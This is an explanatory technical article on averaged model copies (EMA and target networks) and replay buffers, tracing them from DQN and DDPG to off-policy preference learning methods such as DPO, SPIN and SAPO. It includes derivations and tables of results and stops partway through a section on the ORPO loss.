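# Averaged model copies and replay buffers in off-policy preference learning for language models

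## Preference learning, off-policy data and moving averages

Preference learning comes late in the training of a language model, when the model can already predict text and follow instructions. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model pick the better one, and adjust the weights so that responses like it become more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the original form of the technique with making ChatGPT's success possible. Preference learning can be awkward to run. The model changes as it trains, so the responses it produced a thousand steps ago may not resemble its current ones. Two runs with identical settings can also end in different places.

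Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, ran into similar trouble earlier, and researchers settled on two remedies. They compute training targets from a second copy of the network that changes slowly (a target network), and they draw training batches from a store of past experience (a replay buffer). Since 2023, researchers have applied both methods to preference learning, where the slow copy is often an average of the model's past weights. They hope to make training more consistent and to use each generated sample more than once.

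### From comparisons to a loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Seen this way it is a policy, written π(y|x). The classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a policy that developers have fine-tuned on good examples. The policy generates pairs of responses, annotators choose between them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r(x, y) that accounts for the choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

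P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it.

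Maximising the reward outright would be a mistake, because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned starting model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the policy π, where π_ref is the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

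Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the penalised problem has an exact solution for any reward function:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

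r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the Z term, and it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What is left contains only the policy and the reference. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts the policy in training where the optimal one stood and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, define the margin

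m = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

and the DPO loss is −log σ(β·m), averaged over the dataset. The saving is considerable. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once and DPO two, by the count of Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

The gradient of this loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−β·m) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

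Training steps against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−β·m) is the pair's weight. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 1/2. Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen response has lost 10 units of log-probability while the rejected one has lost 30. The margin is 20, the scaled margin is 2, and the weight has fallen to about 0.12. At a margin of 50 the weight is below 0.01, and the pair contributes almost nothing to training. A pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −20, has weight 0.88, so a mislabelled pair also keeps influencing the policy. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can cause the model to degenerate.

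The chosen response loses probability in this example, which Lambert describes as a typical pattern, since the loss depends only on the gap. A margin of 20 is not extreme either, because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *From r to Q*). A shift of 0.1 on each of 200 tokens is enough to produce it.

"Well separated" here means relative to the reference. Even if the starting model already made the chosen response a thousand times more likely than the rejected one, the pair still begins at weight 1/2. With a fixed reference, a second pass over a pair the policy has learned well has less effect than the first. Moving the reference to the current policy would return the margin to zero and the weight to 1/2.

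### The source, age and reuse of samples

Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Training is offline if no new data is collected while it runs, and online otherwise. A sample is on-policy if the current policy produced it, and off-policy if an older or different model did. People describe standard DPO as "offline" or "off-policy", often as if the two terms meant the same thing.

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats on-policy training as a special case of online training. Its method has a setting F, the number of times in a run of T steps that the current policy generates new pairs for annotation. The run is offline when F = 1 and on-policy when F = T, since the policy then generates new pairs at every step. For values in between, the run is online, but most of its training batches are off-policy.

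Other papers use "online" and "off-policy" less consistently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a method as online if feedback arrives in real time, and notes that some researchers call RLHF offline when its reward model stays fixed. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers only the origin of the response, so a replayed response from an earlier version of the policy is off-policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly refreshed dataset is in effect an online one. That seems right, and it is a good reason to apply these terms to the data rather than to the loss function.

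Training is rarely strictly on-policy. Waiting for perfect synchronisation between generation and training slows the work down, and according to Lambert, generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Two quantities help describe how off-policy training is. Staleness is the number of policy updates between a sample's generation and its use, and the replay ratio is the average number of times each generated sample enters a gradient update.

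Suppose a policy generates 1,000 pairs at step 0 and trains on them in batches of 40. One pass takes 25 steps, and by step 50 each pair has served twice. The replay ratio is 2, while staleness climbs from 0 in the first batch to 49 in the last. Either number can change without the other:

| Generation schedule over 50 steps | Pairs generated | Replay ratio | Highest staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs at step 0, two uses each | 1,000 | 2 | 49 |
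| 2,000 pairs at step 0, one use each | 2,000 | 1 | 49 |
| 40 new pairs at every step, one use each | 2,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 new pairs at every step, used then and at the next step | 1,000 | about 2 | 1 |

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues deletes each pair after a single use, so its replay ratio is 1 whatever the value of F. The pairs can still be old when they are used. The summarisation runs last 625 steps, and with F = 2 a pair may be used some 312 steps after it was generated. Summaries from those runs beat human-written ones in 80.2 per cent of comparisons, compared with 72.0 per cent for offline DPO and 77.2 per cent for DPO with new pairs at every step. Old samples evidently did not prevent a good result, but this is not a clean test of staleness, because the method also uses the model that generated the pairs as its reference. The same open-source reward model labelled the pairs and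 judged the summaries, so the win rates measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

Researchers disagree about whether fresher data is better. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* concludes that on-policy generation is the key to the advantage of online methods. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tried all four orders of on-policy and off-policy pairs over two rounds of DPO and found that the better source differed from model to model. It argues that off-policy pairs help more early on, when the model is still learning the preferences, and on-policy pairs help more later. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 also used off-policy data, taking the chosen responses from one Qwen model and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen model. Data is therefore not necessarily worse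 for being stale or far from the current policy.

### Moving averages and their half-life

The slow copy of a policy is usually an exponential moving average (EMA) of its weights. At each update, every weight in the average moves a little towards the corresponding weight in the policy:

average ← ρ · average + (1 − ρ) · policy

The retention rate ρ is the share of the old average kept at each update. The copy receives no gradients. Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023) observe in *How to Scale Your EMA* that it takes little compute and is a working model. It is, however, a different model from the one in training. The averaging applies to weights, not probabilities, so the EMA model's output is not simply the average of the earlier policies' outputs.

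How slow is slow? After n updates, the old average's share has shrunk to ρⁿ. Setting ρⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(ρ), and if an update comes only every k gradient steps, then

half-life = k · ln(0.5)/ln(ρ)

With ρ = 0.999 and an update at every step, the half-life is 0.6931/0.0010005, or about 693 steps. With ρ = 0.5 and an update every second step, it is 2 steps. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, chose this second setting. The two averages have little in common beyond the name. In a run of 625 steps, the slow one would still consist of the starting weights by more than half at the end, which makes it nearly a frozen reference. The fast one is the policy with a short delay. (For a hard update, which copies the policy outright every k steps, ρ is zero and the formula is no help; the interval k is the number to look at.)

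The coefficient multiplies the old average in some papers and the new weights in others. The ρ of Busbridge and colleagues and the α of Yin and colleagues multiply the old average. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), α multiplies the new policy weights, so the paper's α = 0.6 is a retention rate of 0.4, with a half-life of less than one step. The τ in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) and *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) also multiplies the new weights. *Soft Actor-Critic* uses τ = 0.005, which is a retention rate of 0.995 and a half-life of 138 steps. Entering 0.005 as the retention rate by mistake would replace 99.5 per cent of the average at every step.

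A half-life in steps also does not account for batch size, so two papers that use the same coefficient with different batch sizes average over different numbers of examples. If each batch holds κ times as many examples, one update replaces κ smaller ones, and Busbridge and colleagues show that the retention rate ρ should then become ρ^κ. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives the same rule for the averages inside optimisers. Under this rule, increasing the batch size from 64 to 256 changes the retention rate from 0.999 to about 0.996 and the half-life from 693 steps to 173, which keeps the half-life at roughly 44,000 examples.

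### What would count as evidence

Showing that training is consistent requires either the spread of scores across repeated runs with different random seeds or the scores of successive checkpoints from one run. Yin and colleagues attribute more consistent training to their averaged model and buffer, but their main results give a single score per model, with no spread, and a higher average score is not evidence of consistency.

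Xu and colleagues report the standard deviation of win rates over three seeds. On summarisation, moving from offline to on-policy pairs cut it from 2.4 points to 0.4 for DPO and from 5.3 to 0.6 for a related loss, IPO, but raised it from 0.3 to 0.9 for a third loss, SLiC. These figures are suggestive at best, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Assuming normally distributed scores, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

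Some of the variation comes from the test rather than the training. The Olmo 3 team repeatedly evaluated unchanged models, and Lambert reports standard deviations of 1.48 points on GPQA (hard science questions), 0.88 on IFEval (instruction following) and 0.22 on MMLU (general knowledge). A one-point lead on IFEval between two single runs could easily be noise. Repeating the evaluation on the same checkpoint reduces this part of the variation, but measuring the variation from training requires more training runs.

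An average of a policy's weights changes less from step to step than the policy itself, so its curve is almost certain to be smoother. The informative comparison is between policies trained with and without the averaged model. That comparison should also measure quality, since a model that never changes is perfectly consistent even if its outputs are poor.

Sample reuse is useful if it gives equal quality from fewer generated samples. In the example above, this can be tested by comparing a run that uses 1,000 pairs twice each with a run that uses 2,000 pairs once each, with all pairs from step 0 and both runs covering the same 50 steps. If the results agree to within the spread over seeds, reuse has avoided the need to generate 1,000 pairs. Comparing the first run with one that generates new pairs at every step would mix the effect of reuse with that of staleness, and comparing two passes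 over a dataset with one pass shows only whether more training helps. The saving matters most for reasoning models, whose answers take the most compute to generate because they can run to 100,000 tokens or more.

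## Target networks and replay buffers in deep Q-learning

Target networks and replay buffers became standard through deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to play video games from the screen image and the score. At each step the program observes a state s (the last few frames), takes an action a (a joystick movement), receives a reward r (the change in score) and reaches a new state s′. Researchers call the record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), a transition.

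The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If the estimates are correct, the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This relation is the Bellman equation, and Q-learning turns it into a training rule. For each transition the algorithm computes a target

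y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))².

### Why the target moves

In Q-learning, the target includes the network's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping, so the target changes during training, unlike the fixed correct answers in ordinary supervised learning. Suppose a transition has a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the network values the best next action at 10. The target is then 10.9. If the current estimate for (s, a) is 10, training might raise it to 10.5. But s and s′ are consecutive moments of the same game and look almost identical, so the same weight update probably raises the estimate for s′ too. If that estimate also rises to 10.5, the target becomes about 11.4, and the gap between estimate and target is still about 0.9.

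In *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Brunskill (2022) blames moving targets and correlation between samples for divergence, meaning estimates that grow without limit. Thirty-two consecutive frames of a game all push the weights in much the same direction and contain much less information than 32 frames from different games.

### DQN's buffer and its periodic copy

Mnih and colleagues (2013) dealt with correlation first, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their deep Q-network (DQN) kept the most recent million frames in a replay buffer, and the algorithm drew 32 transitions uniformly at random from the buffer for each update. Using the same architecture and almost identical settings for seven Atari games, DQN beat earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three.

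Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for using a replay buffer. Each transition can contribute to many updates, random sampling breaks up the correlation between consecutive transitions, and the buffer weakens a feedback loop between the policy and its data. If the policy shifts towards moving left, the new transitions come mostly from the left side of the screen, and training on those alone can leave the policy stuck in poor behaviour or make it swing back and forth. The buffer mixes in transitions from many earlier policies.

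Replay works only with an algorithm that can learn from an older policy's actions. Q-learning can, because the reward and next state that follow an action don't depend on which policy chose it. The algorithm recomputes the target from current estimates every time it draws a transition, so only the stored state, action, reward and next state have to remain valid.

The 2013 runs never diverged, but the average score fluctuated from one test to the next even as the network's predicted values rose steadily. Mnih and colleagues explain that a small change in the weights can greatly change which states the policy visits.

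In the 2013 pseudocode, the algorithm computes targets with the same weights it is training. The 2015 version of DQN added a separate target network. The algorithm copies the current weights into this network every C updates (C was set to 10,000) and computes all targets from that copy until it makes the next one. In the example above, the target would stay at 10.9 until the next copy, however much the estimate for s′ rose. According to Brunskill, the target network doubles the memory requirement but not the computation time.

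DQN reuses its samples heavily. The 2015 program makes one update for every four actions and draws 32 transitions each time, so the average transition is used eight times before it leaves the buffer. Each transition stays in the buffer for 250,000 updates, which is the buffer's capacity divided by the four transitions that arrive per update. Transitions therefore become extremely stale by the standards of preference learning. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) uses the same calculation for queues of stored examples in other kinds of training.

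To find out how much each device contributed, the 2015 team ran DQN on five games with every combination of the two. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, reproduces the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
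| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay alone did better than the target network alone on every game except Seaquest. Adding the target network to replay raised scores further, by 21 per cent on Enduro and up to about 250 per cent on Seaquest. Without either device, the deep network sometimes did worse than a linear model. In Brunskill's slides, the linear model scored 62 on Enduro, 2,345 on River Raid and 656 on Seaquest, about twice the deep network's scores.

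Each score is the highest result from tests run every 250,000 frames during 10 million frames of training, across three learning rates. An agent that reached 317 on Breakout and then collapsed would have the same score in the table as one that stayed at 317. The ablation is therefore good evidence that both devices improve what an agent can learn from a given number of frames, but almost no evidence about consistency. It also cannot separate the benefit of reusing samples from the benefit of shuffling them, because the replay buffer does both.

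### Soft updates

With a periodic copy the lag is uneven. Just after copying, the target network is identical to the network in training, and just before the next copy it is C updates old. Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the copy with a small step after every update, so that the target network became an exponential moving average. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), controls simulated robots. The actions there are continuous quantities such as torques, and searching for the best one at every step would take too long. DDPG therefore trains a second network, the actor μ, to output an action, while the Q-network, called the critic, evaluates it. Both have averaged copies, and the target is

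y = r + γ · Q_avg(s′, μ_avg(s′))

Lillicrap and colleagues set τ to 0.001, a retention rate of 0.999, and report that they needed averaged copies of both networks to train the critic consistently without divergence. The method is still in use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), for example, applies DDPG with τ = 0.005 to a simulated underwater robot that follows pipelines.

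The DDPG experiments are more informative about consistency than the Atari ablation because they report both the average and the best score across five runs. The control condition has a replay buffer but no target networks. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions, and 1 to a planning program with full access to the simulated physics.

| Task | With target networks: average | Best | Without: average | Best |
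|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.676 | 0.936 | 0.078 | 0.917 |
| Pendulum | 0.946 | 1.021 | 0.099 | 0.951 |
| Hard cheetah | 1.311 | 1.990 | −0.031 | 1.411 |
| Single reacher | 0.981 | 1.102 | 1.010 | 1.083 |

On hopper, the best scores with and without target networks are practically equal, but the average without them is close to that of random actions, so the agent could evidently learn the task without target networks but usually failed to. The average was higher with target networks on 26 of the 27 tasks. The exception was the single reacher, which was easy either way. The average and maximum of five runs measure spread only crudely, but the pattern is what one would expect if slow targets made success more repeatable.

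Information about a distant reward reaches the value estimates of earlier states only through the target network, so updating that network slowly delays it. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge that this may slow learning, but judge that the gain in stability greatly outweighs the delay.

### A case where the copy does not help enough

A target network does not remove the cause of divergence. The standard example, which goes back to work by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in the 1990s, has two states and a single weight w. The estimated values of the first and second states are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, every reward is zero, and γ is 0.9. Both true values are zero, so the correct weight is zero.

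Suppose training updates only the first state, starting from a positive w. The target is 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w, which is always higher than the estimate w. With learning rate α, one update gives

w ← w + α · (1.8w − w) = (1 + 0.8α) · w

At α = 0.1, the weight grows by 8 per cent with each update, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its initial value.

When the algorithm computes the target from a frozen copy w⁻, the target stays at 1.8w⁻ and w settles there. It appears to converge, but the next copy sets w⁻ to this new value, and w then settles at 1.8 times that. If the algorithm copies every 100 updates, w grows 1.8-fold over 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold, though the growth is still exponential. A soft update also gives exponential growth, in smaller steps. With a retention rate of 0.999 and a network that fits its target at once, the average grows by 0.08 per cent per update and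 doubles about every 870 updates.

The factor of 1.8 depends on which states training visits. Let the second state lead back to itself, so that its own target is also 1.8w⁻, against an estimate of 2w. Fitting both states equally means minimising

(w − 1.8w⁻)² + (2w − 1.8w⁻)²

and the solution is w = 1.08w⁻. The weight still grows, but only by 8 per cent per copy. If updates to the second state are more than twice as frequent as updates to the first, w shrinks towards the correct answer. A program that learned only from its own current behaviour would visit the second state far more often, since it never leaves it. Data from another source need not have those proportions.

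This is why off-policy data is part of the "deadly triad", along with bootstrapping and function approximation (estimating many values with shared weights). Any two of the three are usually manageable. In *Lecture 6* from an earlier year's course, Brunskill (2020) attributes the problem to the fitting step, because the exact Bellman update always brings estimates closer together, but fitting a restricted function to the result can push them apart again.

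Shangtong Zhang, Hengshuai Yao and Shimon Whiteson proved convergence for several off-policy algorithms with linear value estimates in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021). Besides the target network, their proofs use a ridge penalty on large weights and projections that keep the weights within a bounded region. In the two-state example, minimising (w − 1.8w⁻)² + η · w² gives w = 1.8w⁻/(1 + η), so each copy shrinks the weight when η exceeds 0.8. The penalty can introduce bias, because the algorithm converges to the solution of the penalised problem, but it introduces none in this example because the correct answer is zero.

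These proofs don't cover deep networks, which in practice behave better than the example might suggest. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues found in 2018 that unbounded divergence was rare in deep Q-learning on Atari. More often, the values grew very large early in training and then recovered. A target network therefore helps stabilize training but doesn't guarantee stability in general.

### What to keep, and how often to use it

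Uniform sampling treats a routine moment and a rare success alike. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) instead draws transitions with large errors more often. If pᵢ is the absolute difference between target and estimate for transition i, plus a small constant, the probability of drawing it is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

Setting α to 0 restores uniform sampling. At α = 0.6, a transition with ten times the error of another comes up about four times as often. The algorithm gives frequently drawn transitions less weight in the update to correct for the bias from non-uniform sampling. DQN with prioritized replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

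Prioritized replay has two weaknesses. Its stored errors go out of date, because the algorithm updates a transition's priority only when it samples that transition. A large error can also come from noise, and DPO's weighting has the same problem with mislabelled pairs. Researchers have since applied prioritized sampling to language models, for instance in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026).

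How large a buffer should be is harder to settle, because enlarging it changes two things at once. It holds more varied samples and also older ones. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, varied capacity and age separately. The two are linked by the number of updates per new transition:

age of the oldest sample = capacity × updates per new transition

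For DQN that is 1,000,000 × 0.25 = 250,000 updates. Fedus and colleagues call the 0.25 the replay ratio. Multiplying it by the batch size of 32 gives the average number of times each transition is used, which is 8.

Their main experiments used Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, on 14 Atari games with three seeds each. All runs had the same number of updates. The table gives the median percentage change in performance relative to the default setting:

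| Age of oldest sample (updates) | Capacity 100,000 | Capacity 1 million | Capacity 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | −31.9 | +16.9 | not run |
| 250,000 | −70.0 | 0 (default) | +18.3 |
| 2.5 million | −78.1 | −56.8 | +28.7 |
| 25 million | −74.9 | −77.4 | −54.6 |

Larger buffers did better at every age, with one small exception among the oldest samples, and younger samples generally did better at a given capacity. Fedus and colleagues suggest that more on-policy data may improve performance. But the number of updates is fixed, so runs with younger samples also collected more transitions. Reducing the age from 250,000 to 25,000 in the middle column takes ten times as many new transitions, and some of the 16.9 per cent gain may come from the extra data.

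Cells on the same diagonal require the same amount of new data. At 8 uses per transition, performance goes from −31.9 to 0 to +28.7 as the buffer gets larger and its oldest samples get older. With the supply of new samples fixed, Rainbow therefore gained more from the variety of a larger buffer than it lost from the age of the samples. At 80 uses per transition, with a tenth of the new data, the results are −70.0, −56.8 and −54.6, so reusing each sample ten times as much did not make up for the missing new data at any buffer size.

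In the column for 10 million, however, cutting the maximum age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the median. Fedus and colleagues attribute this to Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are so rare that a buffer of recent samples may contain none. The original DQN also gained nothing from a tenfold larger buffer. Its score changed by 0.1 per cent, while Rainbow's rose by 28.7 per cent. Fedus and colleagues attribute the difference to Rainbow's use of n-step returns, which add up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate. The usefulness of old samples seems to depend at least as much on the algorithm as on the samples.

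Later agents tolerate more reuse. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that top-performing agents now commonly make four or more updates per environment step, sixteen times DQN's rate, and that some studies have raised the rate by an order of magnitude without loss of performance. The large losses at 80 uses therefore apply to Rainbow as Fedus and colleagues ran it, and don't show how much reuse a language model can tolerate.

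### When the stored rewards expire

Atari games have fixed scoring rules, so a stored reward stays correct. When a model of human preferences supplies the rewards, stored rewards become outdated whenever that model changes. *PEBBLE* (Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, 2021) addresses this problem in a system that teaches simulated robots from human comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot's policy then trains on the predicted rewards with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm that uses a replay buffer and averaged target networks.

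As more comparisons come in, the reward model improves and the rewards in the buffer become obsolete. Training on them would mix the judgements of many different reward models. PEBBLE therefore passes every stored transition through the new reward model and overwrites the old reward:

(s, a, r_old, s′) → (s, a, r_new(s, a), s′)

The stored states and actions are still accurate records of what happened in the simulator, so the robot need not repeat them. Lee and colleagues found that relabelling the rewards improved learning in a test on a four-legged walking robot. The method depends on keeping the states and actions separate from the rewards, which go out of date, and on being able to recompute the rewards with little effort. A reward model can do this, but asking people to compare thousands of old clips again would require the human effort that the method is meant to save.

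### What carries over to preference learning

The original reason for a target network is mostly absent in language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, find that nearly all current methods learn from the outcome of the complete response, and that bootstrapping from value estimates remains largely unexplored. DPO has no value estimates at all. Its labels come from outside and its reference model stays frozen, so there is no self-computed target to slow down. An averaged copy of the policy has to do some other job:

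| Job of the averaged copy | What it does | What it usually replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Sets the zero point for the margin in a loss such as DPO's | A frozen starting model |
| Generator | Writes responses for the policy to train on | The current policy |
| Opponent | Supplies the responses that the policy's own must beat | The current policy or a recent checkpoint |
| Anchor | Sets the point from which a KL penalty measures drift in online reinforcement learning | A frozen starting model |

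How much the older results prove depends on the last column. An averaged copy used as the generator or opponent slows down a model that would otherwise change with every update, much as in DQN. An averaged copy used as the reference or anchor changes during training, whereas that model would otherwise stay fixed. The training objective then depends on the policy's own past, which is the kind of circularity that target networks were meant to control. The stability of DQN and DDPG is therefore not a reason to use an averaged copy as the reference or anchor, though there may be other good reasons.

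Replay buffers carry over more directly to preference learning. A person's recorded preference between two responses stays valid as the policy changes, just as a transition does. If a reward model or the policy itself supplied the label, a later version might label the pair differently, so relabelling is an option, as in PEBBLE.

A preference label becomes less relevant as the policy changes, because a comparison between two responses that the policy has almost stopped producing gives little guidance on the ones it produces now. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) measured something similar in reasoning training, using a filter that admits stored groups of answers only if they still fit the current policy. Older groups passed less often, but the filter also rejected some of the newest, so age alone is only a rough guide to which samples are still worth using.

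## Self-Augmented Preference Optimization: an averaged generator and a buffer of rejected responses

Self-Augmented Preference Optimization (SAPO), which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, brings an averaged copy of the policy and a replay buffer into preference learning together. It needs prompts and good responses, but no ready-made preference pairs. The averaged copy rewrites part of each good response, the result serves as the rejected response, and a buffer stores the pairs for training. (Other methods share the abbreviation. SWIFT's *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO)* describes an unrelated technique that replaces hard clipping in GRPO, a common algorithm for reasoning training, and Qwen uses the name for that technique too.)

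### Self-play fine-tuning

SAPO builds on Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned what it could from ordinary fine-tuning. It averaged 58.14 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Another epoch of fine-tuning on the same good responses lowered the average to 57.23, although the model's own responses were still worse than those in the dataset.

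SPIN uses this gap as a source of preference pairs. The dataset's response y is the chosen one, and the model's own response y′ to the same prompt is the rejected one. Nobody judges the two. At the start of iteration t the current policy π_t generates a y′ for every prompt, and training then minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))])

This is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference. Chen and colleagues describe it as a game in which the policy learns to distinguish the dataset's responses from those of its own previous version, the opponent. One frozen copy therefore serves as reference, generator and opponent, and a hard update replaces it at the end of each iteration.

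Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when the policy's distribution equals that of the data. They also derive where a single iteration would end if training reached the exact minimum of the loss:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · (p_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(1/β)

If we take logarithms and ignore the normalising constant, each iteration multiplies the log-ratio between data and policy by 1 − 1/β. At β = 1 the policy reaches the data distribution in one iteration, and at β = 5 the gap shrinks by a fifth. But Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in every iteration except the last, which makes the factor −9. A response twice as likely under the data as under the policy would end up 512 times as likely under the policy as under the data. This didn't happen in the experiments, presumably because two epochs at a low learning rate don't get near the minimum. The theorem therefore identifies the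 right stopping point but gives little assurance that training at these settings will reach it.

The scores improved over four iterations, to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. The same starting model scored 61.31 after DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

SPIN already reuses samples heavily. Each iteration generates 50,000 responses, and from the second iteration onwards the training set also includes the 50,000 from the previous iteration. With two epochs per iteration, most responses are used four times and the last 50,000 are used twice, which gives 700,000 uses of 200,000 responses, a replay ratio of 3.5. At the batch size of 64, the oldest responses are 6,250 steps old when they are last used.

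Chen and colleagues also tried training for longer on the first set of responses. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and further epochs never matched the next iteration's score. This suggests a limit to reuse, but the next iteration changes the reference model as well as the responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh data. Reusing responses would not have saved much time anyway. Generation took 1.45 hours per iteration on eight GPUs, compared with 4.32 hours of training in the first iteration and 8.64 in the others. Eliminating generation would have shortened the first iteration by 25 per cent and the later ones by 14 per cent.

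Chen and colleagues compare SPIN to a curriculum that runs from easy to hard, because the early rejected responses are easy to tell from the dataset's and the later ones are harder. Yin and colleagues claim the same for SAPO. Neither group measures difficulty. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that if the generated response is identical to the chosen one, the loss is constant and the pair has no effect on the policy. The pair still has weight 1/2 in the DPO gradient, but the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities cancel. Harder pairs may therefore be pairs with less to learn from. *SPACE* (2025) reports that SPIN's performance peaks and then declines, which is a poor result for a curriculum.

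### How SAPO makes and stores a pair

Yin and colleagues object that SPIN generates its responses in one block, so that by the end of an iteration the policy has moved away from the model that wrote them. SAPO generates during training instead:

1. Take a prompt x and its chosen response, and cut the response into three consecutive segments, A, B and C.
2. Give the EMA model the prompt and A, and let it write a new segment B′ in place of B.
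3. Store A, B′ and C together as the rejected response, paired with the original. Once the buffer is full, each new pair pushes out the oldest.
4. Draw a training batch from the buffer, with a weight for each pair that is inverse to its past use.
5. Update the policy with DPO or another pairwise loss.
6. Every second step, move the EMA model halfway towards the policy.

The published pseudocode for step 2 differs from the text by also passing B to the generator. The text's version is presumably the intended one, since a model given B could copy or continue it instead of writing an alternative.

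Since both responses begin with A, the probability of A drops out of the DPO margin. The policy's part of the margin is

[log π(B|x,A) − log π(B′|x,A)] + [log π(C|x,A,B) − log π(C|x,A,B′)]

and the reference's part has the same form. The first bracket compares the original segment with the rewritten one. The second contains the same words C twice, and training makes them more probable after B and less probable after B′. This could help the policy write coherent endings, since C was composed to follow B, but it could also be mostly noise.

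Rewriting a segment of 256 tokens takes less compute than generating a whole response. It also keeps the two responses close in length, so the policy can't learn which one to prefer from length alone. SAPO's models wrote shorter answers than SPIN's in all four comparisons below, though the reason is uncertain.

Like SPIN, the method assumes that B′ is worse than B. No person or model checks this, and when B′ is better, the policy trains on a mislabelled pair. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the dataset limits what the method can achieve.

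### A loss without a reference model

SAPO works with two losses. One is DPO. The other, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), comes from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, and combines fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage. It starts from the average log-probability per token:

log P(y|x) = (1/m) · log π(y|x)

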